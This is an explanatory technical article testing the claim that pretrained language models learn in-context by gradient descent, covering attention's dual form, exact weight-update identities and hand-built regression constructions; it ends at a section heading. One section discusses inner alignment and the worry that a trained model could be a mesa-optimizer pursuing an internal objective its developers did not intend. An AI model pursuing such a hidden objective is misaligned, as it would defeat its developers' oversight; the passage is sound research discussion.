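# Testing Whether Pretrained Language Models Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent

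## The claim that in-context learning is gradient descent

In-context learning is a language model's improvement on a task when its prompt contains worked examples, while its weights (the numbers set in training) stay the same. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its correct label. The query is the new input the model must answer. In the zero-shot case, the model answers the same query without demonstrations. OpenAI's GPT-3 made in-context learning widely known in 2020, though its developers had trained it to predict the next word of ordinary text, not to learn from prompts.

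One explanation of in-context learning is that the model in effect runs gradient descent on the demonstrations. Gradient descent is the procedure used to train neural networks, so on this account the network does a small amount of training while it reads the prompt. *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?* (Dai, Sun and colleagues, 2022) proposed a bold version of the idea, in which in-context learning is understood as implicit fine-tuning of the model itself. *Learning without training* (2025) still called implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis. The idea is appealing because researchers have studied gradient descent for decades and understand in-context learning poorly. But "in-context learning is gradient descent" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest is often taken as evidence for the strongest.

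### What a language model computes

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities are its output distribution. Pretraining adjusts the model's weights to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in a very large body of text.

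Almost all current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. At each layer the model holds one vector per token, the hidden state. Attention is the step that moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each hidden state by three weight matrices to get three new vectors: a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. (The query vector is a different thing from the query in a prompt; the shared name is unfortunate.) To update token $i$, the head takes the dot product of that token's query vector $q_i$ with the key vector $k_j$ of every token $j$ up to and including $i$. A function called softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to one, and the head uses them to average the value vectors:

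$$b_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j(q_i \cdot k_j)$$

The numbers $a_{ij}$ make up the head's attention map. A small feed-forward network then transforms the result for each token separately and passes it to the next layer. In GPT-type models, a token can use information only from itself and earlier tokens, and a layer only from the layers below it. Both restrictions matter for whether a forward pass could be gradient descent.

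Gradient descent needs a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's answers are. The gradient gives the direction in weight space along which the loss rises fastest, and the procedure moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. For a model $M$ with weights $\Theta_0$ and $N$ demonstrations $(x_i, y_i)$, one step is

$$\Theta_1 = \Theta_0 - \eta\, \nabla_{\Theta} \left( \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{J}\big(M_{\Theta_0}(x_i),\, y_i\big) \right)$$

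where $\mathcal{J}$ is the loss on one example and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Take a model with a single weight, $y = wx$, and start at $w = 1$. The demonstration is $x = 2$, $y = 6$, and the loss is the squared error. The model predicts 2, the gradient is $2x(wx - y) = -16$, and with a learning rate of 0.05 the weight moves to 1.8. The prediction rises to 3.6, still wrong but closer.

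The formula above is full-batch gradient descent, which averages the gradient over all the examples before each step, so their order cannot matter. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) takes a step after each example or after a few, so its result can depend on the order.

### The same two examples, used twice

Dai and colleagues worked with classification tasks and a fixed template. With their template for sentiment, a prompt with two demonstrations and a query looks like this:

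> Sentence: The film is a delight. Sentiment: positive
>
> Sentence: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: negative
>
> Sentence: A warm and funny script. Sentiment:

The model reads all three lines, and the experimenter compares the probabilities it gives to "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The model's weights do not change.

Fine-tuning changes a pretrained model's weights by taking gradient steps on examples, and it can use the same two demonstrations. The experimenter feeds in the line about the film, computes the loss, takes a gradient step, and does the same with the line about the plot. The fine-tuned model then gets the third line alone. If in-context learning is gradient descent on the model's weights, the fine-tuned model should behave like the original model given the full prompt.

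Fine-tuning and in-context demonstrations both help. On SST2, a set of movie-review sentences, Dai and colleagues tested a GPT-type model with 1.3 billion parameters (weights), using up to 32 demonstrations. It classified 70.5% of validation examples correctly zero-shot, 73.9% after fine-tuning and 92.7% with the demonstrations in the prompt. A 2.7-billion-parameter model went from 71.4% to 76.9% and 95.0%. The in-context figures are somewhat inflated, because the experimenters searched over random seeds for the set of demonstrations that did best on validation. But they also tuned the learning rate for fine-tuning, and a gap of 18 or 19 points is strange for two procedures that are supposed to be the same. The gap isn't conclusive, since the fine-tuning made only one pass over the examples and changed only the key and value matrices, and another recipe might have come closer.

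### Three claims under one name

The comparison above would test the whole-model claim, which is that in-context learning in a pretrained model matches gradient descent on that model's own weights.

The more modest sub-model claim is that the large model contains a much smaller one, such as a linear function, encoded in its activations or in a subset of its weights. On this view, the forward pass runs gradient descent on the small model and leaves the rest unchanged.

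The existence claim is that some transformer weights, set by hand or trained for the purpose, carry out gradient descent on examples in the prompt. It is about what the architecture can express, so it can be true even if language models trained on text don't do this.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024) draw this distinction with two hypotheses in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* Hypothesis 1 is that in-context learning is algorithmically equivalent to gradient descent, on the whole model or a sub-model, for any transformer weights that result from pretraining on unlabelled data and any well-defined task. Hypothesis 2 is that for a given task there exist transformer weights for which the equivalence holds. Equivalence means that the original model, given the demonstrations and the query, produces the same output as the model updated by gradient descent, given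 the query alone, for every choice of demonstrations and every query from the task.

A single construction is enough to establish Hypothesis 2 for a task, and such constructions exist for linear regression, whereas one clear counterexample refutes Hypothesis 1. Shen and colleagues concede that a claim about every pretrained model and every task may be too strong, and that a version restricted to certain tasks or numbers of demonstrations might be more reasonable, but they could not specify the restrictions. That is a fair reason not to make too much of any single refutation. Defenders of the account still need to specify the restrictions, because the claim is hard to test without them.

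Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023) point out in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* that the two groups of papers use "gradient descent" to mean different things. In the regression studies, the gradient is that of a small function, usually $f_\theta(x) = \theta^\top x$. For squared error on one example, it is $2(\theta^\top x - y)\,x$, and it is quite believable that an attention layer could do the subtraction and multiplications this requires. Dai and colleagues instead take gradients of the transformer with respect to its own weights. An ordinary training run computes those by sending error signals back from the output through every layer, and no comparably short formula exists. Deutch and colleagues call the hypothesis that in-context learning mimics fine-tuning of the model itself the strong correspondence, and they regard the two uses of "gradient descent" as incompatible.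 A proof about the small function therefore lends very little support to the whole-model claim. It bears on the sub-model claim only if somebody can show that pretrained models contain such a function.

### What the regression studies showed

The studies behind the existence claim used small transformers and synthetic regression problems. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can carry out one gradient step on a linear model. They then trained transformers on sequences of 40 number pairs $(x, f(x))$, with a new random linear function for each sequence, and compared the predictions with those of textbook algorithms. One-layer models came closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the fit was still poor. Models with two to four layers came closest to ridge regression,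 which is least squares with a penalty on large weights. Those with eight or more matched ordinary least squares, the exact solution that gradient descent approaches step by step. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, proved that for a single attention layer without the softmax, the best possible weights on random regression problems perform exactly one step of preconditioned gradient descent, in which a matrix rescales the gradient before the step. Training can therefore lead to gradient descent, at least in a very simple network, but it led to better algorithms in the deeper networks of Akyürek and colleagues. Both papers trained and tested their models only on linear regression problems, each presented as examples followed by a query.

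Shen and colleagues call the regression recipe the "ICL objective" and contrast it with next-word prediction, the objective used to train real language models. Under the ICL objective, the designer picks a family of tasks, draws one at random, lays out its examples in a fixed pattern and penalises the model for wrong answers to the query. Shen and colleagues point out that the model is then tested on the same restricted family of tasks it trained on, and that training biases it towards inputs made up of input-label pairs. A language model's training text does not consist of neat sequences of labelled examples, and how training on such text produces the ability to use demonstrations is itself a subject of research. Akyürek and colleagues stated that they trained directly for in-context learning, and left it to later work to find out whether language models also follow known learning algorithms.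 *Context Collapse* (2026) is less careful. It defines in-context learning as something large language models do, but supports the gradient descent view with results from transformers trained on regression.

### Why inner alignment researchers took an interest

Inner alignment is the problem of ensuring that a trained model pursues the goal its training rewarded. A central worry is that the model may be a mesa-optimizer, a trained model that is itself an optimizer. It would search among outputs or plans for those that score well on an internal objective, which may differ from the one its developers intended. For years mesa-optimizers were a theoretical possibility with few candidate examples. If GPT-type models learned from a prompt by running gradient descent on their own activations, layer by layer, then training them to predict the next word would have accidentally produced mesa-optimizers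 in systems that people already used. Researchers could study these directly and perhaps find out what they optimize.

Most readers on alignment forums who went through the papers came away less excited. Some of their objections concerned the tasks. If a prompt gives the capitals of France, England and Spain and then asks for Germany's, the model already has the answer in its weights. The examples mainly show that a plain factual answer should come next, since without them another quiz question would be just as natural. By contrast, the task in a regression prompt is always clear, and the prompt contains everything needed to solve it. It is also unclear what function and loss a gradient step would use for the question about Germany. Other commenters questioned the word "optimizer". The regression transformers compute a fixed formula that happens to match a gradient step on squared error,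 and the same circuit can't be given a different objective. They are therefore not optimizers if the definition requires an explicitly represented objective. A looser definition would include them, but reducing squared error on a handful of number pairs is very different from making plans about the world. Neither objection settles whether pretrained models learn in-context by gradient descent, which the safety argument depends on.

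### The tests

The core experiments on pretrained models date from 2022 to 2024 and used models of 1.3 to 7 billion parameters, small by present standards, so their results are about models of that size and period. Someone who wants to run or judge such a test can choose among these:

- Rewrite attention to the demonstrations as a change of weights, and note what the algebra leaves out to get there.
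- Compare the weights that the hand-built constructions require with the weights of a real model.
- Fix the fine-tuned model for the comparison: which weights move, on what loss, with what learning rate and for how many steps. Every test that sets a prompt against fine-tuning depends on this choice.
- Measure whether demonstrations and fine-tuning push the model's internal vectors in the same direction, and repeat the measurement on an untrained model, which cannot learn in context.
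- Shuffle the demonstrations and see how much each method's answers change.
- Trace which layers can influence which. Ordinary fine-tuning uses information from the top of the network to change the bottom, and a forward pass has no such route.
- Compare probabilities over the whole vocabulary as well as accuracy on the labels.
- Put wrong labels on the demonstrations.
- Teach the same new facts by prompt and by fine-tuning, and compare what the model can then infer from them.
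- Extract a task vector, a hidden state from a prompt with demonstrations that makes the model do the task when inserted into a run without them, and ask whether the gradient descent account would lead anyone to expect it.

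## Rewriting demonstrations as a change of weights

The theoretical case for the whole-model claim rests on algebra by Dai and colleagues, who rearranged the formula for an attention head whose prompt contains demonstrations until the demonstrations appeared as a change to a weight matrix. They interpreted that change as the result of gradient descent. They started from an older result that goes in the opposite direction, from gradient descent to attention.

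### From gradient descent to attention

Consider a single linear layer, which multiplies its input $x$ by a matrix $W_0$, and train it by gradient descent on inputs $x'_1, \dots, x'_n$. For each input, the loss has a gradient with respect to the layer's output. Multiplying that gradient by minus the learning rate gives the error signal $e_i$, which points in the direction the output should move. By the chain rule, the update to the weights is the outer product $e_i x_i'^\top$, a matrix that holds every entry of $e_i$ multiplied by every entry of $x'_i$. After training, the layer's output on a new input is

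$$\Big(W_0 + \sum_i e_i x_i'^\top\Big)\,x = W_0 x + \sum_i e_i\,(x'_i \cdot x)$$

The sum on the right is attention without the softmax. The new input is the query, the old inputs are the keys, and the error signals are the values.

The one-weight model from earlier, whose weight went from 1 to 1.8 in one step, is an example. The input in that step was 2, and the error signal was $-0.05 \times 2(2 - 6) = 0.4$. For a new input of 3, the original weight gives 3 and the attention-like sum adds $0.4 \times (2 \times 3) = 2.4$. The total is 5.4, which equals the updated weight's output, $1.8 \times 3$.

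This way of writing a trained layer is called its dual form. Researchers have known it since the 1960s, as Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) note in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, which uses it to see which training examples contribute to a network's predictions. The result is exact, but it describes a layer that gradient descent actually trained.

### Reading the formula backwards

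Dai and colleagues began with an attention head instead. Let the columns of $X'$ be the hidden states of the demonstration tokens and those of $X$ the hidden states of the query's own tokens. $W_K$ and $W_V$ are the head's key and value matrices, and $q$ is the query vector of the token it is updating. If one drops the softmax and a constant scaling factor, the head's output is

$$W_V X (W_K X)^\top q + W_V X' (W_K X')^\top q = (W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{ICL}})\,q$$

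$$W_{\text{ZSL}} = W_V X (W_K X)^\top, \qquad \Delta W_{\text{ICL}} = \sum_i (W_V x'_i)(W_K x'_i)^\top$$

Without demonstrations the second term disappears, so $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ (ZSL stands for zero-shot learning) plays the role of the initial weights. Like the update to the trained layer, $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ is a sum of outer products, but with value vectors in place of the error signals, so Dai and colleagues call the value vectors "meta-gradients". They also write the output of a fine-tuned head as $(W_{\text{ZSL}} + \Delta W_{\text{FT}})\,q$, and list "both perform gradient descent" as the first thing in-context learning and fine-tuning have in common.

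Gradient descent on a linear layer changes the weights by a sum of outer products, but any matrix can be written as such a sum, so this form alone doesn't show that a weight change comes from gradient descent. The argument therefore depends on whether the parts of the formula for the demonstrations' weight change correspond to the parts of the gradient descent formula.

### The missing softmax

In a real head the attention weights add up to one, so whatever weight the demonstrations get comes out of the weight on the query's own tokens. Write $\lambda$ for the total share that goes to the demonstrations. In the first layer, where the demonstrations have not yet altered the query's hidden states, and leaving aside any effect of token position, the output is

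$$(1 - \lambda)\, b_{\text{zero-shot}} + \lambda\, b_{\text{demo}}$$

where $b_{\text{demo}}$ is what the head would produce from the demonstrations alone. In the dual form, the zero-shot output stays whole and the demonstrations add to it. With the softmax, a head that puts 90% of its weight on the demonstrations keeps a tenth of its zero-shot output. And because $\lambda$ depends on $q$ through exponentials, no fixed matrix multiplied by $q$ can describe what the demonstrations do.

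Dai and colleagues acknowledged that they had analysed a relaxed form of attention, and that the real mechanism "may be more complex". Evidence from regression suggests that the relaxation matters. In *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) trained softmax attention layers on regression, the problem for which the gradient descent construction works best. A layer with one head could not match gradient descent. A layer with two heads did much better, because the heads' errors had nearly opposite signs and cancelled when added, but it still had difficulty reaching the same loss.

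### Initial weights that change with the query

A trained layer stores $W_0$ and uses it for every input. $W_{\text{ZSL}}$ contains $X$, so it differs for every query and for every token within a query. The demonstrations do not change the model's stored weights, $W_K$ and $W_V$.

Fine-tuning, by contrast, changes the stored matrices. If the changes are $\Delta W_K$ and $\Delta W_V$, the relaxed head's output becomes $(W_V + \Delta W_V) X X^\top (W_K + \Delta W_K)^\top q$, and multiplying this out gives

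$$\Delta W_{\text{FT}} = \Delta W_V X X^\top W_K^\top + W_V X X^\top \Delta W_K^\top + \Delta W_V X X^\top \Delta W_K^\top$$

Every term in the change from fine-tuning contains the query's own tokens, while $\Delta W_{\text{ICL}}$ contains none of them. Fine-tuning changes how the head processes the query's tokens, whereas demonstrations give it additional tokens to attend to. The two might still have the same effect on a given query, but that would have to be shown empirically, because writing both as "$W_{\text{ZSL}}$ plus something" does not establish it.

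### Where is the loss?

An error signal measures the model's mistake, so it shrinks as the prediction improves. If the one-weight model keeps taking steps on the same demonstration, its prediction goes from 2 to 3.6 to 4.56, approaching the correct 6, and the error signals are 0.4, 0.24 and 0.144. A value vector, by contrast, is a fixed matrix times a hidden state. Nothing in that formula subtracts a prediction from a label or makes the values shrink as the model gets better at the task. If a prompt contains the same demonstration twice, both copies contribute the same value vectors in a first layer without position information, and the supposed update doubles.

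The order of the tokens creates a further difficulty. Dai and colleagues fine-tuned their comparison model to predict each next token. In the line about the film from the earlier prompt, the error signal at "Sentiment:" depends on how the model's prediction there differs from the next token, "positive". The value vector at "Sentiment:" cannot depend on this label, because the label comes later in the prompt. The head can get the label only from "positive" itself, which is useful only if the hidden state there also carries information about the film. Regression constructions often avoid the problem by putting each input and its label into a single token.

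Earlier layers could, in principle, compare a prediction with a label and write the difference into the hidden states for later layers to use as a real error signal. The dual form gives no reason to expect such layers in a pretrained language model, so anyone who claims they exist has to find them.

### Momentum attention

The dual form did lead Dai and colleagues to one new prediction. Optimisers often use momentum, which means that each step follows a running average of past gradients, with the older ones counting for less. If value vectors are gradients of a sort, they reasoned, then attention might also benefit from momentum. They added a running average of the past value vectors to the head's output:

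$$\text{MoAttn}(V, K, q_t) = \text{Attn}(V, K, q_t) + \sum_{i=1}^{t-1} \eta^{\,t-i}\, v_i$$

Here $\eta$ is a number between 0 and 1, not the learning rate. Dai and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models from scratch, one with this change and one without. The change lowered perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 15.14 to 15.02 on validation texts of 1,024 tokens. Mean accuracy on six in-context learning datasets, with up to 32 demonstrations, rose from 51.9% to 54.7%. Accuracy improved on all six, by between 0.3 points on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, and 6.3 points on IMDB film reviews. They took these gains as further support for their account.

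Their paper also supports a rival explanation, because it notes that momentum "explicitly strengthens the recency bias of attention" and that other researchers had already found such a bias helpful for language modelling. With $\eta = 0.5$, the previous token's value vector is multiplied by 0.5 and that of the token ten back by about 0.001. Extra information about the last few words helps a language model whether or not attention is related to gradients.

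The added term also differs from the one the dual form implies. In the dual form, the gradient from token $i$ is the outer product $v_i k_i^\top$, so momentum would add $\sum_i \eta^{t-i} v_i (k_i \cdot q_t)$. The term that Dai and colleagues used has no keys or query vector, so it adds the same recent values whatever the current token is. Separating the two explanations would require a third model with a different kind of recency bias, and several training runs of each model. Dai and colleagues compared one modified model with one standard model, so the experiment gives little support to the gradient descent account.

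### An exact identity that holds for any change

One can get rid of the approximations by looking for the weight change somewhere else. In a transformer block, the attention step feeds a feed-forward network, whose first operation is to multiply its input by a matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the input for the query token when the prompt has no demonstrations, and $a + d$ the input when it has them. Then, as long as $a$ is not zero,

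$$W(a + d) = \left(W + \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2}\right) a$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side and using $a^\top a = |a|^2$ gives $Wa + Wd$, which proves the equation. So a network with its original weights and the demonstrations gives the same result as one with altered weights and no demonstrations. The change in weights is an outer product, which is a rank-one matrix.

Take $W = \text{diag}(1, 2)$, $a = (1, 0)$ and $d = (0, 1)$. The left-hand side is $W(1, 1) = (1, 2)$. On the right, $Wd = (0, 2)$, and

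$$W + \frac{W d\, a^\top}{|a|^2} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

which, multiplied by $a$, also gives $(1, 2)$.

The identity is true for every $d$. Suppose the prompt contains gibberish instead of useful demonstrations, and $d$ is $(5, -3)$. Then $W(a + d) = (6, -6)$, and the formula gives an altered matrix, with rows $(6, 0)$ and $(-6, 2)$, that sends $a$ to $(6, -6)$. Since an equivalent weight change exists for helpful, useless and harmful prompts, its existence can't show that the change follows a gradient, or that any learning took place.

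The altered matrix is also specific to one query. Suppose another query has $a = (0, 1)$, and the demonstrations again add $d = (0, 1)$. The true result is $W(0, 2) = (0, 4)$, but the matrix computed for the first query gives $(0, 2)$, the same as the original weights give without demonstrations. Fine-tuning produces one set of weights for all queries, and this difference is the main way the identity falls short of the whole-model claim.

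### Learning without training

This identity is the core of *Learning without training*, by Benoit Dherin and colleagues at Google Research. They prove that the rank-one matrix above is the smallest matrix (measured by the sum of its squared entries) that can be added to $W$ to give the rest of the network the same input, and that adding it doesn't change how $W$ acts on vectors at right angles to $a$. They extend the result to a stack of blocks with skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. There, each block needs a change to a bias vector as well as to the matrix. The theorem holds for any attention weights, including random ones, and even if attention is replaced by a different mechanism, such as a recurrent network.

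Each token added to the prompt changes the equivalent weight matrix a little, producing a sequence $W_0, W_1, W_2, \dots$ Dherin and colleagues show that every step in this sequence is a gradient step on some loss. But the loss for each step is a linear function of the weights whose slope comes from the change that has already happened, and a remark in the paper concedes that this can be done for any sequence of matrices. The result therefore does not prove the whole-model claim. For example, a single weight that moves at random from 1.8 to 0.5 has taken an exact gradient step on the loss $1.3w$ with a learning rate of 1. Such a loss has no minimum and does not involve correct answers.

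Dherin and colleagues instead locate the content of the result in the fact that the gradient measures how much each token changes the attention output. They also say that the model never computes the weight update, and claim only that the output is the same as if it had. To connect the result to a real objective, they use a special case with linear attention, a feed-forward network reduced to a single linear layer, and key, query and value matrices chosen by hand. There, the weight change is exactly one step of full-batch gradient descent on a least-squares loss. This is the existence claim again, and they present it as such.

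Dherin and colleagues ran all their experiments on small transformers trained on linear regression with two input features. In a ten-layer model, the outputs with the prompt and with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. The identity is a theorem, so correct code had to produce this agreement. The comparison with fine-tuning is more informative, because it could have failed. In a one-layer model, they updated the feed-forward matrix by SGD, one example at a time, with a tuned learning rate, and computed the equivalent weight change for a prompt with the same examples. The test loss fell in a similar way under both procedures, and the two weight changes pointed in closely aligned directions. They regard this as evidence that the changes follow the task's objective even with softmax attention. But the evidence covers only that one-layer model, which had been trained to solve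 exactly these regression problems. SGD on the examples moves toward the same solution, so some resemblance is expected, and the experiment doesn't show what happens in a model trained on ordinary text.

With a recurrent network in place of the attention layer, the identity still held, but the successive weight changes no longer converged as the prompt grew. Recurrent networks are known to be poor at in-context learning. The identity therefore holds for both good and bad in-context learners, and telling them apart requires another measurement.

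### From the identity to pretrained models

Actual language models differ in detail from the blocks in that proof, and two later papers address the differences. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to every token position, to blocks after the first, and to blocks that normalise their inputs in the standard place. Its formula needs only the feed-forward network's input with and without the context, and it works for any two vectors. Innocenti and Achour checked it on a five-layer regression transformer and left language models for later work.

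*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) covers the designs of current open models such as Gemma and Llama, which have no bias vectors. It applies the calculation to pretrained Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters and to Falcon 7B. The procedure runs the original model with the full prompt, records the output of every layer, and then solves layer by layer for the weight changes that reproduce those outputs without the prompt. With 32-bit arithmetic, the altered Gemma model always produced the same next token as the original. With the 16-bit format common in practice, agreement fell to 87.5%, and a more stable version of the formula restored it to 100%.

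These figures measure rounding error. The procedure needs the prompted model's internal results before it can build the weight changes, and it builds new ones for every token of the answer. One of the test prompts contained no demonstrations and asked for a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of an annoyed robot, so the equivalence is hardly specific to in-context learning. Infinitely many other weight changes would also work. Goldwaser and colleagues note that, in theory, changing the final layer alone would be enough, though this runs into practical problems. They argue that the changes are more than algebraic rearrangements because they can be expressed as gradient steps on a loss of the type Dherin and colleagues used, but that construction works for any sequence of matrices. In their limitations, they accept that the equivalence does not imply that a transformer executes this learning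 algorithm.

A stronger test would build one weight change from the demonstrations, keep it fixed, and check whether it works on new queries. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Wunder and colleagues, 2025) took a step in this direction with a "thought patch", a single weight change fitted to approximate the exact changes for a set of representative tokens as closely as possible. Dherin and colleagues found that a similar patch, fitted on up to 100 queries, came close to matching the full prompt on new queries, though only in a one-layer regression model.

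On a pretrained model, the result was much worse. Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tested a rank-one update modelled on the one from Dherin and colleagues, as a baseline in a study of other ways to edit weights. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with about half a billion parameters, and six simple tasks, such as finding antonyms, naming capitals and doubling numbers:

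| Method | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.3% |
| Sixteen demonstrations in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Fixed update modelled on the identity | 12.8% |
| Rank-one fine-tuning of one matrix | 88.2% |

The fixed update, the only fixed version that Skianis and Likas tried on a pretrained model, reached 58.8% on capitals and got nothing right on translation or arithmetic. Rank-one fine-tuning nearly matched the demonstrations, so a single small change to the weights is enough for these tasks and gradient descent can find it, but the identity did not yield it. Skianis and Likas describe the 58.8% as the result of their own implementation, which they tuned only for the choice of layer and the size of the change, so a more careful version might do better.

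### Retrieval and policy gradients

Two papers from 2026 extend the analogy to new settings. In *In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied it to systems that fetch documents and place them in the prompt. They proved that one linear attention layer can carry out one gradient step on a simplified, linear version of the retrieval problem, and a trained linear layer came very close to that step. With nonlinear layers and real regression datasets, the match stayed close for bike-sharing records, whose features are bounded and fairly uniform, but weakened for California house prices, whose features are skewed. For large language models, they trained a separate network to predict the update that gradient descent would make and applied that update to the model, which doesn't test whether a forward pass performs gradient descent. Li and colleagues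 say they are not claiming that real systems literally run gradient descent as they answer.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2026), in *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, considered prompts that contain several of the model's own earlier answers to a question, each with a numerical score. Policy gradient methods, a family of reinforcement learning algorithms, adjust a model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more probable. Kaneko and Baldwin constructed attention weights that sum the answers in proportion to their scores, and showed that in a simplified model this sum equals a policy gradient update if the scores average zero.

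They then tested pretrained models from the Llama 3, Olmo 3 and Qwen3 families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. For each answer in the prompt, they compared its score with the change in the model's probability for that answer. The rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.74 on DROP, a reading comprehension test, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems. When they shuffled the scores among the answers, the correlations dropped to between −0.03 and 0.03, so the models were responding to the scores themselves.

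This is a real finding about pretrained models, but one would expect it from any model that can read the scores and follow instructions, since the prompt ended with a request for a higher-scoring answer. Kaneko and Baldwin also found that the changes in probability shrank roughly in proportion to the number of answers in the prompt, as their formula predicts. Softmax attention tends to produce the same pattern without a policy gradient, because its weights sum to one, so each additional answer leaves less for the others.

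## Comparing toy constructions with real model weights

The identities in the previous section hold for any weights, so checking them on a real model could never count against the gradient descent account. The constructions behind the existence claim are more useful for testing because they specify the weights a layer needs to take a gradient step, which can be compared with those of a pretrained model. Shen and colleagues made this comparison with LLaMA-7B and GPT-J, which have about 7 and 6 billion parameters, and found a poor match in the number of zeros in the weights, the size of the step, and the way the weights change during pretraining. Their checks are easy to repeat, but each is weaker than it first appears.

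### A gradient step in four matrices

The construction they examined most closely comes from *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*. It packs each demonstration into one token $e_i = (x_i, y_i)$, with the input in the first $N_x$ entries and the label in the last $N_y$. The layer uses attention without the softmax. Besides key, query and value matrices it has a projection matrix $P$, which multiplies the head's output before the layer adds it to the token. As Shen and colleagues restate them, the matrices are

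$$W_K = W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} I_x & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ W_0 & -I_y \end{pmatrix}, \qquad P = \frac{\eta}{N}\, I$$

where $I$, $I_x$ and $I_y$ are identity matrices, $N$ is the number of demonstrations, and $W_0$ holds the initial weights of the small linear model that the layer is supposed to train.

The key and query matrices keep a token's input and delete its label, so the attention score between a demonstration and the query is the dot product of their inputs, $x_i \cdot x$. The value matrix applies the small model to the demonstration's input and subtracts the label, which gives the prediction error $W_0 x_i - y_i$. The value vectors of Dai and colleagues lack this subtraction. The projection matrix multiplies the result by the learning rate and divides it by the number of demonstrations.

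In the one-weight model from earlier, the initial weight is $W_0 = 1$ and the demonstration is the token $(2, 6)$. The query token holds the input 3 and the negative of the initial prediction, so it is $(3, -3)$. The demonstration's value vector is $(0, -4)$, its key is $(2, 0)$, and the query vector is $(3, 0)$. The loss in this construction has a factor of one half, so $\eta = 0.1$ gives the same step as before. The dot product of the key and query is 6, so the layer adds $0.1 \times (-4) \times 6 = -2.4$ to the query token's second entry, which becomes $-5.4$. Flipping the sign gives 5.4, the prediction of the updated weight 1.8.

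The layer also changes the demonstration's label entry from 6 to 4.4. A second layer with the same matrices computes the error as $2 - 4.4 = -2.4$, which equals the updated model's error, $3.6 - 6$. A stack of such layers therefore takes one gradient step per layer.

Shen and colleagues object that nobody had shown how to reach the hand-built weights by training. That is true of pretraining on text, but von Oswald and colleagues did reach them by training on regression. After they corrected for scale, the matrix products of a trained one-layer linear model matched the construction almost perfectly, and averaging the trained and hand-built weights gave a model with the same loss. The match was weaker in more realistic networks. In deeper models with separate weights for each layer, averaging worked only for some random seeds, and layer normalisation, like softmax, made the trained models behave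 less like gradient descent. Hill, Eyre and Creager, in *Transformers Don't In-Context Learn Least Squares Regression*, found that transformers trained on regression prompts also fail when the distribution of prompts shifts, which a model running least squares should not do.

### Counting zeros

The matrices above consist mostly of zeros. Shen and colleagues set $N_x = N_y = 4{,}096$, the length of a hidden state in LLaMA-7B, so each matrix has $8{,}192 \times 8{,}192 = 67{,}108{,}864$ entries. The key matrix contains only 4,096 ones, so 99.994% of its entries are zero. In the value matrix, $W_0$ can fill a quarter of the entries and the identity block adds another 4,096, which leaves 74.99% zeros.

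These dimensions make the construction twice as wide as the real model, whose hidden state of 4,096 numbers has to hold both the input and the label. With 2,048 entries for each, 99.988% of the key matrix is zeros, so correcting the dimensions makes no practical difference.

Weights in a trained network are almost never exactly zero, so Shen and colleagues counted those below a small threshold. The share in LLaMA-7B was far lower than the construction requires, as was the share in GPT-J. It stayed almost constant across layers for the key and query matrices, and fell slightly with depth for the value matrices.

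The trouble is that the number of zeros depends on the coordinates in which a model stores its information. Take tokens with one input entry and one label entry, so that the key matrix is 2 by 2, and rotate every token by 45 degrees. The construction still works if its matrices rotate too, and the key matrix changes as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

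The two versions of the construction compute the same predictions, although three quarters of the entries are zero in the first and none are in the second. In the regression experiments, the designers put inputs and labels in separate coordinates, so the trained weights were naturally sparse in those coordinates. There is no reason to expect a language model to keep sentence features in one half of its hidden state and label features in the other.

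A 4,096-by-4,096 identity matrix would look sparse by this measure because 99.98% of its entries are zero, even though it passes every input through unchanged. The threshold is also arbitrary. Doubling all the key weights and halving all the query weights leaves every attention score unchanged but changes how many weights fall below the threshold.

Rank, the number of independent directions to which a matrix responds, is a better quantity to measure because rotation doesn't change it. In the construction with 8,192 dimensions, the key and value matrices each have rank 4,096, half the maximum. But low rank alone can't confirm the account either. Each of the 32 attention heads in a LLaMA-7B layer reduces the hidden state to keys and queries of 128 numbers, so the product of a head's key and query matrices has rank at most 128, whatever the model learned. Low rank would be evidence only if the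 few remaining directions were the ones the account requires.

### The step size

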